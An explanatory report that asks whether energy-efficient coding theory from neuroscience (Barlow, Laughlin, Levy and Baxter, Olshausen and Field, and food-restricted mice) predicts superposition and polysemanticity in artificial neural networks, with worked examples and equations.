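# Can energy-efficient coding theory predict superposition and polysemanticity in neural networks?

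## What do superposition, polysemanticity and efficient coding mean?

A neuron in an artificial neural network is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. A layer shows superposition if it holds more separate pieces of information than it has neurons. Efficient coding is an older idea from neuroscience. Fred Attneave and Horace Barlow proposed decades ago that nerve cells make the best use of limited resources to carry information about the world. Artificial networks have limited resources too, so efficient coding might predict when each of their neurons will represent one thing and when it will represent several.

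### Neurons, features and directions

An artificial neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, each made up of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum and outputs the result, which is called its activation. The standard function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The number of neurons in a layer is its width. A layer of width m outputs m numbers, so its activations on any input form a point in m-dimensional space, with one axis for each neuron.

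Large language models are transformers, where the word "neuron" has a narrower meaning. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result to it. Attention layers carry information from one token to another, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one token at a time. In an MLP layer, one weight matrix turns the token's vector into a longer list of hidden units, each hidden unit applies its nonlinearity, and a second matrix turns the list back into a vector of the original size. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses "neurons" to mean these hidden units, and in this usage the residual stream has dimensions but no neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap,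 2026) describes each neuron as multiplying one fixed vector by its activation and adding the product to the residual stream.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "there is a curve here". Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider three and lean, without much attachment, towards properties to which a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron. They also treat features as directions in activation space. If feature i has the value fᵢ and the direction wᵢ, the state of the layer is a weighted sum:

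h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

In a familiar example, the word vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". This doesn't show that the individual axes mean anything. One could apply an invertible linear transformation to all of a model's word vectors, undo it in the next set of weights, and get a model that behaves identically but has entirely different axes. An MLP layer doesn't allow this, because its nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately and so singles out the neurons' own axes. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. It makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

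### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Tigges and colleagues point out that the label depends partly on what one counts as a single concept, since responses that look unrelated may share a regularity. Researchers disagree about how many neurons in language models are polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues thought that neurons in these models rarely correspond to a clean feature, whereas Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable as they are.

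Superposition is a property of the layer rather than of any one neuron: the layer represents more recoverable features than it has dimensions. Since m dimensions have room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, some feature directions must then overlap. Overlap has a price. Suppose all directions have length one and a later layer reads feature 1 by projecting h onto w₁. It gets

w₁·h = f₁ + f₂(w₁·w₂) + f₃(w₁·w₃) + …

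and everything after the first term is interference, error that comes from other features. The word "recoverable" matters as well, because anyone can assign a thousand directions to a space of ten dimensions; the test is whether the values come back out. The survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, makes this exact. One decoder must read every feature in the set with a score R² of at least 1 − ε, where R² is one minus the mean squared error divided by the feature's variance, and ε is a tolerance fixed in advance.

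People often treat the two terms as synonyms. A rotation shows that they differ. Take two neurons and two features, and let each feature have a neuron to itself, so that w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). Both neurons are monosemantic. Now turn both directions by 45 degrees:

w₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and w₂ = (−1, 1)/√2

The neurons now output (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and (f₁ + f₂)/√2. Each responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. But the two features still have perpendicular directions in a two-dimensional space, so they don't interfere. Projecting onto w₁ still returns exactly f₁, and rotating the axes back restores the original code. The same holds at any width. Elhage and colleagues note that every neuron can help represent every input even when the layer holds no more features than it has dimensions.

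The example only works if neurons can output negative numbers. Whenever f₂ exceeds f₁, the first neuron's output should be negative, but a ReLU would output zero and lose the difference. Biological neurons have the same constraint, called nonnegativity, because a firing rate cannot be negative.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest example of superposition, which has two features and one dimension. Each feature is present (1) with probability p and absent (0) otherwise, independently of the other. The network stores them with opposite signs, h = f₁ − f₂, and a later layer reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h).

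| Features present | Probability | Stored value h | What the ReLUs return |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | neither |
| first only | p(1 − p) | 1 | first only |
| second only | p(1 − p) | −1 | second only |
| both | p² | 0 | neither (an error) |

The scheme fails only when both features occur together, which seldom happens if they are rare. The score for each feature is R² = 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 0.89 for p = 0.1 and 0.99 for p = 0.01. At p = 0.01, the two features occur together on one input in ten thousand. The decoder needs the nonlinearity to discard the negative half of the signal. A purely linear decoder cannot do this, so its R² never exceeds 1/2, however rare the features are.

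If the first feature gets the dimension and the second is dropped, the expected squared error is p, compared with 2p² for the shared ReLU code. Sharing therefore has the lower error whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 its error is fifty times smaller. A network that drops a feature can reduce its error slightly by outputting that feature's average value, and sharing then has the lower error only when p is below one third. Elhage and colleagues found that small networks trained on artificial data learn to share dimensions in this way on their own when features are rare enough.

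With more features, collisions take other forms. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) represents the red, green and blue components of colour as directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. Each mixture of at most two components has its own point. When all three can be present, different colours can share a point, as a dark red does with a medium salmon and white does with black.

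### Two meanings of "sparse"

Both examples relied on how often features occur, which is usually discussed in terms of sparsity, but that word is used in two ways. In the literature on superposition, it usually describes the data. Elhage and colleagues define a feature's sparsity as its probability of being zero. In neuroscience, sparseness more often describes the response. Koren and Panzeri (2026), in *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding*, define it as the fraction of neurons active at a given time. (By that definition a very sparse code has low sparseness, an awkwardness that Ivanitskiy and colleagues also regret in the mathematics.) To keep the two quantities separate, this report uses "feature sparsity" for how rarely a feature is present in the data and "activity sparsity" for how few neurons are active on a given input.

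The rarity of features and the number of active neurons can vary independently. If a thousand features are each present on one input in a hundred, ten are present on average, and a layer of a thousand monosemantic neurons will have about ten active. If that code is rotated so that each feature is spread across most of the neurons, nearly all of them will be active on almost every input, though the features are as rare as before. Rare features therefore make quiet neurons possible but don't guarantee them. They also reduce interference between features in superposition, which is why people use the rarity of features to argue for opposite conclusions.

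### Efficient coding and four scarce resources

Efficient coding treats a nervous system as the solution to an optimisation problem. In the form most useful here, the problem is to find the code with parameters θ that will

minimise cost(θ) subject to error(θ) ≤ ε,

that is, keep the required information and pay as little as possible for it. Park and Pillow (2026), in *Bayesian efficient coding*, state it the other way round, fixing a budget and minimising the expected loss, while Koren and Panzeri describe models that minimise the sum of an encoding error and a metabolic cost. All of them describe the same trade-off. A limit of some kind is indispensable. Without one, Park and Pillow observe, a neuron could often encode a stimulus as precisely as one liked simply by firing an arbitrarily large number of spikes.

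The classical theory measures what a code preserves by mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the stimulus from seeing the response. Other measures favour different codes, as Park and Pillow illustrate with a four-option exam. One encoder always narrows the options to two, which carries 1 bit and gives the right answer half the time. Another indicates the right option 80 per cent of the time and a random wrong one otherwise. It carries only 0.96 bits, but most students would prefer it. Rast and Drugowitsch (2020), in *Adaptation Properties Allow Identification of Optimized Neural Codes*, accordingly define the problem by three choices: which aspects of the code can change, how to measure performance, and which constraints apply. The word "efficient" is also ambiguous. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* warns against confusing it with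 saving energy, since in the original theory it meant removing redundancy from a noisy channel.

The theory's predictions therefore depend on which resource is limited, and there are four plausible candidates. The rotation example gives a first idea of how differently these constraints behave.

*Adaptation in auditory processing* lists the number of neurons among the constraints that theorists have studied. The aligned and rotated codes both use two neurons for two features, so a limit on neurons doesn't favor either code. The limit starts to matter when there are more features than neurons, because a code must then either drop some features or superpose them.

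*Activity.* Spikes use energy. Suppose one feature is present with strength 1. The aligned, monosemantic code has a total activity of 1, while the rotated code has 0.71 from each neuron, or 1.41 in total. If energy use is proportional to activity, the monosemantic code uses less. If energy use rises with the square of activity, both codes use 1, so which code is more efficient depends on how energy use grows with activity. Elhage and colleagues would similarly expect energy use in brains to favour sparse codes if it grows linearly with firing rate or more slowly. *Efficient sensory coding of multidimensional stimuli* reports that minimising activity leads to sparse coding, whereas minimising redundancy, the information that neurons share, leads to independent component analysis, a method that separates a signal into statistically independent sources.

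*Connections.* Wiring takes up space and material, and *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) lists it, along with metabolism, among the hard limits on early sensory stages. A later neuron that uses f₁ needs one connection if the code is aligned and two if it is rotated. In a thoroughly mixed layer of a thousand neurons, it needs about a thousand. Here too, a squared penalty is the same for the aligned and rotated codes, because the two smaller weights have the same sum of squares as the single large one.

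*Reliability.* Neurons are noisy, and a code that uses little energy may be useless if noise swamps it. Park and Pillow cite Atick and Redlich's work on the retina, in which the code that keeps the most information smooths its input in dim light, when noise is high, and removes the overlap between neighbouring signals only in bright light. Noise can therefore make redundancy worth keeping. In the rotation example, equal independent noise on the two neurons harms both codes equally. Losing a whole neuron wipes out one feature and spares the other in the aligned code, but damages both features in the rotated code. Which is worse depends, as with the exam, on what the organism or the network needs.

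### Reading a model neuron by neuron

The difference between polysemanticity and superposition matters in practice for interpretability research, which tries to work out what computations a trained network performs. If neurons are monosemantic, listing a model's features means listing its neurons. If neurons are polysemantic only because the features are rotated relative to the neuron axes, some rotation of the axes will separate the features again. In superposition there are more features than axes, so no rotation can give each feature its own axis. Researchers must instead estimate an overcomplete set of directions, usually by training a second network on the activations of the first. Elhage and colleagues tie this problem to safety, because one would like to go through all of a model's features before arguing that no circuit in it carries out some harmful behaviour, and superposition makes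 those features hard to list.

The four shortages favour different codes, and a trained network may face several of them at once, in proportions that nobody chose deliberately. Efficiency in general therefore predicts neither monosemantic nor polysemantic neurons. A prediction has to specify which code each shortage favours and which shortages a given network faces.

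## What does the cost of energy predict about neurons in the brain?

The human brain makes up less than 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its calories, and the cortex accounts for half of that (Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues, 2022, *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*). A theory based on this energy use predicts fairly well how often neurons fire, but it doesn't determine how many features each neuron responds to. When Padamsey and colleagues kept mice short of food, neurons in the visual cortex saved energy but became less selective.

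### Redundancy and the economy of impulses

The theory began with redundancy rather than energy. Attneave argued in 1954 that reducing redundancy made sense of many facts of perception. Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, turned this into a hypothesis about nerve cells: at each sensory relay, where one set of neurons passes signals to the next, the nervous system recodes messages so that redundancy falls and little information is lost. If messages with average information H and duration T travel down a channel of capacity C, then

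redundancy = 1 − H/(CT),

which is the fraction of the channel's capacity that the messages leave unused. To calculate the capacity, Barlow ignored noise and divided time into short intervals, in each of which a nerve fibre either carries an impulse or doesn't. With F fibres, R intervals per second and an average of I impulses per second in each fibre,

C = −FR [(I/R) log(I/R) + (1 − I/R) log(1 − I/R)].

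A code that gives every incoming message its own outgoing message loses no information. It still reduces redundancy if the outgoing channel has a lower capacity. According to the formula, the two main ways to lower that capacity are to use fewer fibres or to send fewer impulses down each one.

Saving fibres conflicts with saving impulses. Suppose 1,000 fibres are each active half the time. They can carry 1,000 bits per interval, using 500 impulses. With 2,000 fibres, each needs to be active only 11 per cent of the time to carry the same 1,000 bits, which takes 220 impulses in total. The optic nerve has to economise on fibres, since it represents the visual world with fewer neurons than any other stage of the visual pathway, as Balasubramanian, Kimber and Berry point out in *Metabolically Efficient Information Processing*. Barlow came to stress "economy of impulses", a phrase he introduced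 in 1969 for the tendency of successive stages to produce equivalent encodings with less and less firing. Later, in *Single Units and Sensation*, he proposed that the sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as possible with the minimum number of active neurons.

### Tests in the eye

In 1981 Simon Laughlin tested one prediction of the theory on the blowfly. Suppose a neuron has M distinguishable levels of response and negligible noise. It can carry at most log₂ M bits, and it reaches this maximum when it uses every level equally often. Its response to a contrast s should therefore be proportional to the fraction of natural contrasts that are no greater than s:

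f(s) = r_max × P(contrast ≤ s).

Such a curve is steep where contrasts are common and flat where they are rare, so the neuron uses most of its response range to distinguish contrasts that the animal often encounters. Laughlin estimated the distribution of contrasts from images of the fly's natural surroundings and found that the predicted curve matched the responses of large monopolar cells, which receive their input from the photoreceptors, well. *Principles of perceptual representation*, a chapter of the textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience*, calls this remarkable because the image statistics fix the whole curve, leaving no free parameters.

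The match between Laughlin's curve and the fly's cells is good evidence for efficient coding, but not for the importance of energy. Laughlin's argument relies on the neuron's limited range. *Efficient Neural Codes under Metabolic Constraints* (Wang, Wei and colleagues) solves the problem with limits on both range and average energy, and Laughlin's curve is the special case in which energy is plentiful. When energy is more limited, the best curve bends downwards, so that small responses become common and large ones rare. If the match in the fly is as close as it looks, those cells behave as though range were the tighter limit.

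Energy matters more when Wang and colleagues analyze pairs of neurons. An ON cell responds more strongly as the stimulus increases, and an OFF cell responds more strongly as it decreases. With ample energy, two ON cells can carry as much information as an ON cell and an OFF cell, but they use twice the energy. When energy is very short, the two ON cells need twice as long as the ON-OFF pair to convey the same information. Wang and colleagues suggest that energy may be one of the main reasons the retinas of many species contain separate ON and OFF cells. This separation was already known, so their analysis offers an explanation rather than a new prediction.

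Atick and Redlich applied the theory to the mammalian retina. Neighbouring points in a natural image usually have similar brightness, so neighbouring photoreceptors largely repeat one another. An efficient retina should send the brain what each point adds to its neighbours. In a simple model, the output of ganglion cell d (ganglion cells are the retina's output neurons) is

x_d = s_d − Σ w_nd s_n + noise,

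where s_d is the light at the cell's own location, and the sum is a prediction of s_d from the surrounding points. Real ganglion cells have receptive fields of about this form, in which light at the centre excites the cell and light in the surround inhibits it. Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, reports that the pairwise correlations in natural images are enough to account for these receptive fields.

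Measurements support the account, with qualifications. Pitkow and Meister found that ganglion cells' activity is much less correlated than the light falling on the retina. Part of the reduction comes from a different source, the cells' high threshold, which keeps them silent until the input is strong. The correlation that remains may be useful because, as Atick notes, redundancy lets a receiver tell signal from noise. Measurements also support the smoothing that Atick and Redlich predict for dim light. Van Hateren found that neural responses to flashes become slower and last longer when the background light is low.

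Ganguli and Simoncelli later predicted how a population should divide its neurons among stimuli. They maximised an approximation to the information carried by a population with a fixed total firing rate. In their solution, common stimuli get more neurons, and those neurons have narrower tuning. Vertical and horizontal edges are more common in natural images than oblique ones, and the preferred orientations of neurons in the macaque primary visual cortex follow the same distribution. Efficient coding can thus predict some aspects of selectivity, at least along a single continuous variable such as orientation.

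### How often should a neuron fire?

None of these tests includes the energy needed to keep a neuron alive between impulses. In *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, Levy and Baxter (1996) included it and found that the codes with the greatest capacity are not, in general, the best when energy use is taken into account.

In the simplest version a neuron is either active, with probability p, or idle. An idle neuron costs one unit of energy per interval and an active one costs r units, so the average cost is

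E(p) = 1 − p + rp = 1 + (r − 1)p.

Without noise, the neuron's output carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per interval. The aim is to get the most bits per unit of energy, H/E. This ratio is zero at p = 0 and at p = 1, since a neuron that never changes carries no information, and it peaks in between, where its derivative is zero. That happens when H′E = HE′:

[log(1 − p) − log p] × [1 + (r − 1)p] = (r − 1) × [−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)].

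After multiplying out, the terms (r − 1)p log p and (r − 1)p log(1 − p) appear on both sides and cancel. What remains is

log(1 − p) − log p = −(r − 1) log(1 − p),

or log p = r log(1 − p), and therefore

p = (1 − p)^r.

The left side rises with p and the right side falls, so the equation has exactly one solution. Substituting it into the ratio gives a maximum efficiency of −log₂(1 − p) bits per unit of energy.

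| Cost of an active neuron (r) | Best p | Bits per interval | Average cost | Bits per unit of energy | The same at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.165 | 0.65 | 2.5 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.033 | 0.21 | 4.3 | 0.049 | 0.020 |

If a neuron uses no more energy when active than when idle, it should be active half the time, which also maximises its capacity. If it uses a hundred times as much energy when active, it should be active in about one interval in thirty. It then conveys two and a half times as many bits per unit of energy as it would if it were active half the time.

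Balasubramanian and colleagues proved a more general result for neurons with many possible outputs, such as different numbers of spikes. Without noise, the most efficient code uses output j with probability e^(−βE_j), where E_j is the energy that output requires and β is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. With only two outputs, requiring energies 1 and r, this reduces to the equation above. If each extra spike requires the same amount of energy, the probability of a response should fall exponentially with the number of spikes, which is why several theorists have looked for exponential distributions of firing rates. Treves, Panzeri and colleagues (1999) trace this proposal to Levy and Baxter and to Baddeley.

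An animal should maximise bits per unit of energy only if it can take its time. Balasubramanian and colleagues contrast an animal exploring its surroundings, which can gather information at whatever rate uses the least energy per bit, with a cheetah chasing a gazelle, which needs information at a certain rate and should get it with as little energy as possible. The cheetah's neurons may have to fire more often than they would if they maximised bits per unit of energy.

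The derivation determines how often a neuron fires, but it does not refer to features. A neuron active on 16.5 per cent of inputs could be responding to one feature present that often, or to any of five unrelated features, each present on about 3.5 per cent of inputs. H(p) and E(p) are the same in both cases.

For rare features, polysemantic neurons can even be more efficient under the formula. Suppose that r = 10 and that features occur independently, each on 1 per cent of inputs. A neuron that responds to one feature is active far less often than is optimal and conveys 0.07 bits per unit of energy. A neuron that responds to any of 18 features is active on 16.5 per cent of inputs and conveys 0.26. Its output alone doesn't identify which of the 18 was present, but it might in combination with the outputs of neurons that respond to different sets. The polysemantic neuron is more efficient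 because neurons use energy even when idle, which penalizes using more of them. Levy and Baxter's problem therefore combines two of the four shortages, neurons and activity, and r sets their relative weights.

### Noise changes which outputs are worth using

A cheap signal is a poor bargain if the receiver often misreads it. Balasubramanian and colleagues showed that in a noisy channel, information lost to noise enters the calculation in the same way as energy. The best probability of output j is now proportional to

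e^(−βE_j − L_j),

where L_j measures how uncertain the receiver remains, on average, after output j is sent. In their example, six symbols cost from 1 to 6 units. Without noise, the cheapest symbol is the most common and the others become exponentially rarer. The authors then let noise turn symbols into their neighbours, so that the two symbols at the ends, the cheapest and the dearest, were misread half the time. The cheapest symbol became less common than the second cheapest. As noise increased, some symbols also dropped out abruptly, a little like a phase transition in physics.

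A neuron uses less energy when it is silent than when it fires. But if it sometimes fails to fire when it should, its silence is ambiguous, and the best firing rate may be higher than Levy and Baxter's formula predicts. Noise can also make it worthwhile to use energy on something other than spikes, such as inhibition. Barta and Kostal (2019), in *The effect of inhibition on rate code efficiency indicators*, simulated neurons that received both excitatory and inhibitory input. At a given firing rate, more inhibition made the response more reliable by damping fluctuations in membrane voltage, but it also narrowed the range of firing rates the neuron could reach. As inhibition increased, the information per unit of energy therefore rose only slightly at first, then fell when inhibition was strong.

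### What a spike costs

Calculating a firing rate from the formula requires a value for r. The usual starting point is the energy budget that Attwell and Laughlin published in 2001. Electrical activity in cells depends on ATP, the molecule that powers the pumps returning ions to their side of the membrane. In the version that Barta and Kostal use, a neuron consumes 0.342 billion ATP molecules per second to maintain its resting potential and about 0.71 billion more for each spike. Of that 0.71 billion, 0.384 billion are used to pump out the sodium that entered during the spike and 0.328 billion to release transmitter. Transmitting information also takes a lot of ATP. Schreiber and colleagues (2002) cite a measurement of more than 100,000 molecules for each bit that crosses one synapse in the blowfly's retina.

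With an interval of 100 milliseconds, these figures imply that an active neuron uses about 22 times as much energy as an idle one. The best p is then 0.10, or one spike per second. An interval of 10 milliseconds raises the ratio r to about 209, but the best firing rate only rises to about two spikes per second. These rates are close to what experimenters observe. In auditory cortex, most neurons fire at around one spike per second, though occasionally much faster.

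The agreement shouldn't carry too much weight, because the calculation leaves out the large currents that flow when a neuron receives input. Counting their energy toward the idle neuron would raise the predicted rate, while counting it toward the spikes that cause them would lower it. Balasubramanian and colleagues found it unclear which is right and suggested treating the energy per spike as a free parameter fitted for each neuron.

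*Principles of perceptual representation* summarises Lennie's 2003 estimate of how many spikes the human cortex has the energy to produce. A spike in human cortex uses about 2.4 billion ATP molecules, 3.3 times as many as in a rat. Given how much glucose the cortex consumes, its neurons can average less than one spike per second. If a strong response means firing at 10 spikes per second for 200 milliseconds, only 0.3 per cent of neurons can respond strongly at once. Even a large temporary rise in glucose use during intense stimulation would allow only about 4 per cent of neurons to fire at 50 spikes per second. The chapter cautions against taking these numbers too literally, but they suggest that most of the cortex must be quiet most of the time.

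Recordings from sensory cortex are consistent with the prediction that few neurons are active at once. A natural image activates about 2.5 per cent of neurons in the primary visual cortex, a sound about 5 per cent of those in auditory cortex and an odour about 10 per cent of those in olfactory cortex. But this low activity doesn't show on its own that energy shaped the code. Any scene contains few of the objects that could have been in it, so a code that represents the causes of a scene will have few active neurons even if energy is unlimited. Olshausen and Field's sparse coding starts from this argument.

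Published estimates of the share of a neuron's energy used for spikes also vary, from 20 to 50 per cent. In the energy budget that Padamsey and colleagues use, spikes account for about 23 per cent of the energy for electrical signalling in grey matter, and excitatory synaptic currents account for 57 per cent. If that is right, a brain could save more energy by weakening its synapses than by firing fewer spikes.

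### What hungry mice give up

Padamsey and colleagues' experiment is the most direct test here because it changed the energy supply and measured both the energy saved and the neural code. They fed one group of adult male mice freely and restricted the other group's food for two to three weeks, until those mice had lost 15 per cent of their body weight. All the mice ate until they were full before the recordings, so any difference reflected the long shortage rather than hunger at the time. The researchers then recorded from excitatory neurons in the primary visual cortex while the awake mice watched natural scenes or moving gratings.

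Excitatory synaptic currents were 29 per cent smaller in the food-restricted mice, which implies that reversing them used 29 per cent less ATP. Imaging with a fluorescent ATP sensor confirmed that the cortex used less energy. The neurons fired as often as before, so the reduction in energy use came from synaptic input rather than from less firing.

Most of the fast excitatory current enters through channels called AMPA receptors, and each channel now let through 37 per cent less. To compensate, the neurons' electrical resistance rose by 22 per cent, so a given current changed the voltage more, and their resting voltage moved 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the threshold for firing. Both changes also amplified random fluctuations in voltage, and weak inputs that should have stayed below the threshold crossed it more often. A neuron that prefers vertical gratings gets weak input from tilted ones,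 so it began to fire for those too. Orientation tuning became 32 per cent broader. A simple model predicted a broadening of 36 per cent from the extra variability alone.

The loss was specific to fine detail. A decoder using the activity of many neurons could tell outdoor scenes from scenes of the home cage equally well in both groups, but in the food-restricted mice it was worse at telling apart scenes from the same setting. In a swimming task where mice had to pick the correct grating, the two groups performed alike when the gratings differed by 10 degrees, but the food-restricted mice did significantly worse at 7.5 degrees. Leptin, a hormone that fat cells release, fell during food restriction. Ten days of leptin supplements restored normal tuning and decoding without extra food.

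The result may not hold for female mice. *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction* (Padamsey, Katsanevaki et al., 2024) compared females with males. Most of the males in its imaging data were from the earlier study. Under food restriction, energy use in the visual cortex fell by 24 per cent in males and orientation selectivity fell by 27 per cent. In females the falls were 12 and 13 per cent, and neither was statistically significant. The groups were too small to compare the effects in the two sexes directly or to rule out a smaller effect in females.

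This experiment is a clear counterexample to the idea that saving energy sharpens selectivity, at least in male mice and over a few weeks. But it fits the broader theory rather well. If precision takes energy, an animal short of energy should encode less precisely. *Shared input and recurrency in neural networks for metabolically efficient information transmission* describes a model in which a cortical area adapts to scarcity by weakening its synapses, much as the mice did, although the model encodes the strength of a stimulus rather than its orientation. The mice saved energy without firing less, so the experiment rules out an inference that people can easily make without noticing, that a neuron that saves energy must fire less and therefore respond to fewer things.

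Their neurons also did not become polysemantic. A neuron that responds to a wider range of neighbouring orientations still responds to orientation, and 80 and 90 degrees are related features. The experiment measured how precisely neurons encode one variable, not how many variables each neuron encodes.

### Is the brain really efficient?

Critics can fairly object that the theory is too easy to adjust. If a neuron doesn't match the predicted optimum, a theorist can add a constraint, change how much energy a spike is assumed to use, or assume a different set of natural stimuli. Barlow said openly that he thought it safest to assume that the nervous system is efficient and to build any proven inefficiency into the hypothesis afterwards. He described his proposals as orientating ideas, to be judged by whether they made sense of known facts and led to fruitful experiments.

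Many different codes can count as efficient, depending on which stimuli they are assumed to encode. DeWeese's *Efficiency measures* gives the example of describing musical instruments with only four words. The words "guitar", "bass", "drums" and "keyboard" would be efficient for a rock band, and the names of the four sections would be efficient for an orchestra. The best way to deal with this is to measure the stimuli and the constraints before looking at the neurons, as Laughlin did with the fly, because the prediction can then turn out to be wrong. The energy predictions for cortex are harder to refute because the cost ratio is so uncertain.

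A second difficulty is that many codes are nearly as good as the best one. In Levy and Baxter's problem with r = 10, any p between 0.1 and 0.25 gives about 95 per cent or more of the maximum efficiency. Barta and Kostal found that their simulated neurons could essentially reach the optimum with a broad range of input distributions. A nearly optimal firing rate is therefore weak evidence that evolution tuned a neuron for efficiency, since the neuron could have reached that rate for other reasons. A match is stronger evidence when the theory predicts a whole curve, as in the fly, than when it predicts a single number.

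The most serious objection here is that information theory doesn't account for what a message means. Barlow proposed a rival hypothesis, in which sensory relays detect "passwords", particular stimuli that matter to the animal. His example was the frog, which snaps at small moving objects and has retinal cells that respond vigorously to them. He thought both hypotheses could be true. Balasubramanian and colleagues defend counting bits in the retina by arguing that the image of a tiger falls on many photoreceptors, so a single retinal neuron can't easily detect its importance. This defence is weaker further into the brain, where neurons can receive information about the whole image and what the animal is doing.

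How selective neurons should be can also depend on what the animal needs. *Principles of perceptual representation* describes a model by Chalk, Marre and Tkačik in which a population of neurons either reconstructs recent stimuli or predicts future ones. The best code for reconstruction is sparse, with highly selective neurons, while the best code for prediction is distributed, with relatively unselective neurons. This is because predictions must be made quickly, and a sparse code gives each neuron only a glimpse of the stimulus.

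## How is sparse coding in visual cortex related to dictionary learning?

Dictionary learning finds a set of directions, the dictionary, such that each observation is a sum of only a few of them. In the 1990s Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied it to photographs and obtained filters resembling those of neurons in the primary visual cortex, V1. Interpretability researchers now apply almost the same mathematics to language models. The neurons are the sparse code in the model of the cortex, whereas a language model's neuron activations are the data from which a second network is trained to extract a sparse code.

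### Filters learned from photographs

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, describe a small patch of an image as a weighted sum of basis functions, each of which is itself a small image:

I(x, y) ≈ a₁φ₁(x, y) + a₂φ₂(x, y) + …

The basis functions φᵢ form the dictionary and are the same for every patch. The coefficients aᵢ change from patch to patch, and each stands for the activity of one neuron. The algorithm chooses both to minimise

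E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ),

where the outermost sum on the left runs over pixels. The squared term is the reconstruction error. The term with λ is a penalty on active coefficients, and σ only sets their scale. For the function S, Olshausen and Field tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −e^(−x²), with similar results. All of them favour concentrating activity in a few neurons. With log(1 + x²), coefficients of 1 and 0 cost 0.69, while two coefficients of 0.71 cost 0.81, although the squares have the same sum.

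The penalty reflects Olshausen and Field's view that natural scenes are themselves sparse, although it looks like an energy cost. Following Barlow, they also wanted the coefficients to be as statistically independent as possible.

Learning alternates between the coefficients and the dictionary. For each patch, the algorithm holds the dictionary fixed and lets the coefficients settle according to

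daᵢ/dt = bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼaⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(aᵢ/σ),

where bᵢ measures how well the patch matches φᵢ and Cᵢⱼ how much φᵢ and φⱼ overlap. A good match excites a neuron, active neurons with overlapping basis functions inhibit it, and the penalty pulls it towards zero. After every 100 patches, the algorithm adjusts each basis function in proportion to aᵢ times the remaining error, averaged over the patches. It also controls the length of the basis functions. Otherwise it could make the penalty negligible by lengthening them and shrinking the coefficients.

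On artificial images built from known sparse components, the algorithm recovered the components, even overlapping ones. Olshausen and Field then trained 192 basis functions on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings. After about 400,000 patches, most of the functions were localised, oriented and selective for one spatial scale, like the receptive fields of simple cells in V1. The learned filters were less elongated, however. They were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for simple cells.

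Principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions that account for as much of the variance as possible, doesn't produce such filters because it uses only pairwise correlations between pixels. Those correlations were enough for Atick's account of the retina, but edges involve relationships among many pixels at once, and the sparseness penalty is sensitive to these.

### More neurons than inputs

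The 1996 dictionary had fewer functions than the patches had pixels. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), Olshausen and Field turned to overcomplete codes, which have more units than the input has effective dimensions. Anatomy suggests that V1 has such a code. *Modeling Inhibitory Interneurons in Efficient Sensory Coding Models* cites estimates of 25 to 50 output fibres for every input fibre in cats and primates. Lewicki and Sejnowski also make a statistical argument for overcompleteness in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, which is that a larger dictionary can approximate the distribution of the data better.

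An overcomplete dictionary can reproduce the same input in many ways, so a penalty on neural activity is used to select one. For example, two neurons with activities x₁ and x₂ might represent the input y = 2 through y = x₁ + 1.3x₂. A penalty on the sum of squares spreads the activity over both neurons, at 0.74 and 0.97. A penalty on |x₁| + |x₂| activates only the second neuron, at 1.54, because the first would need an activity of 2 to reproduce the input alone. The first neuron stays silent even though the input matches it. Because of this competition, neurons no longer respond in strict proportion to their match with the stimulus, which Olshausen and Field proposed as a reason why real simple cells are slightly nonlinear.

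### Is living cortex optimised for sparseness?

Filters of the right shape are limited evidence that the cortex solves this problem. As Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) note in *Convex Efficient Coding*, nobody knows under what conditions sparse coding produces such filters. Artificial networks trained to recognise objects also develop such filters without an explicit sparse-coding objective.

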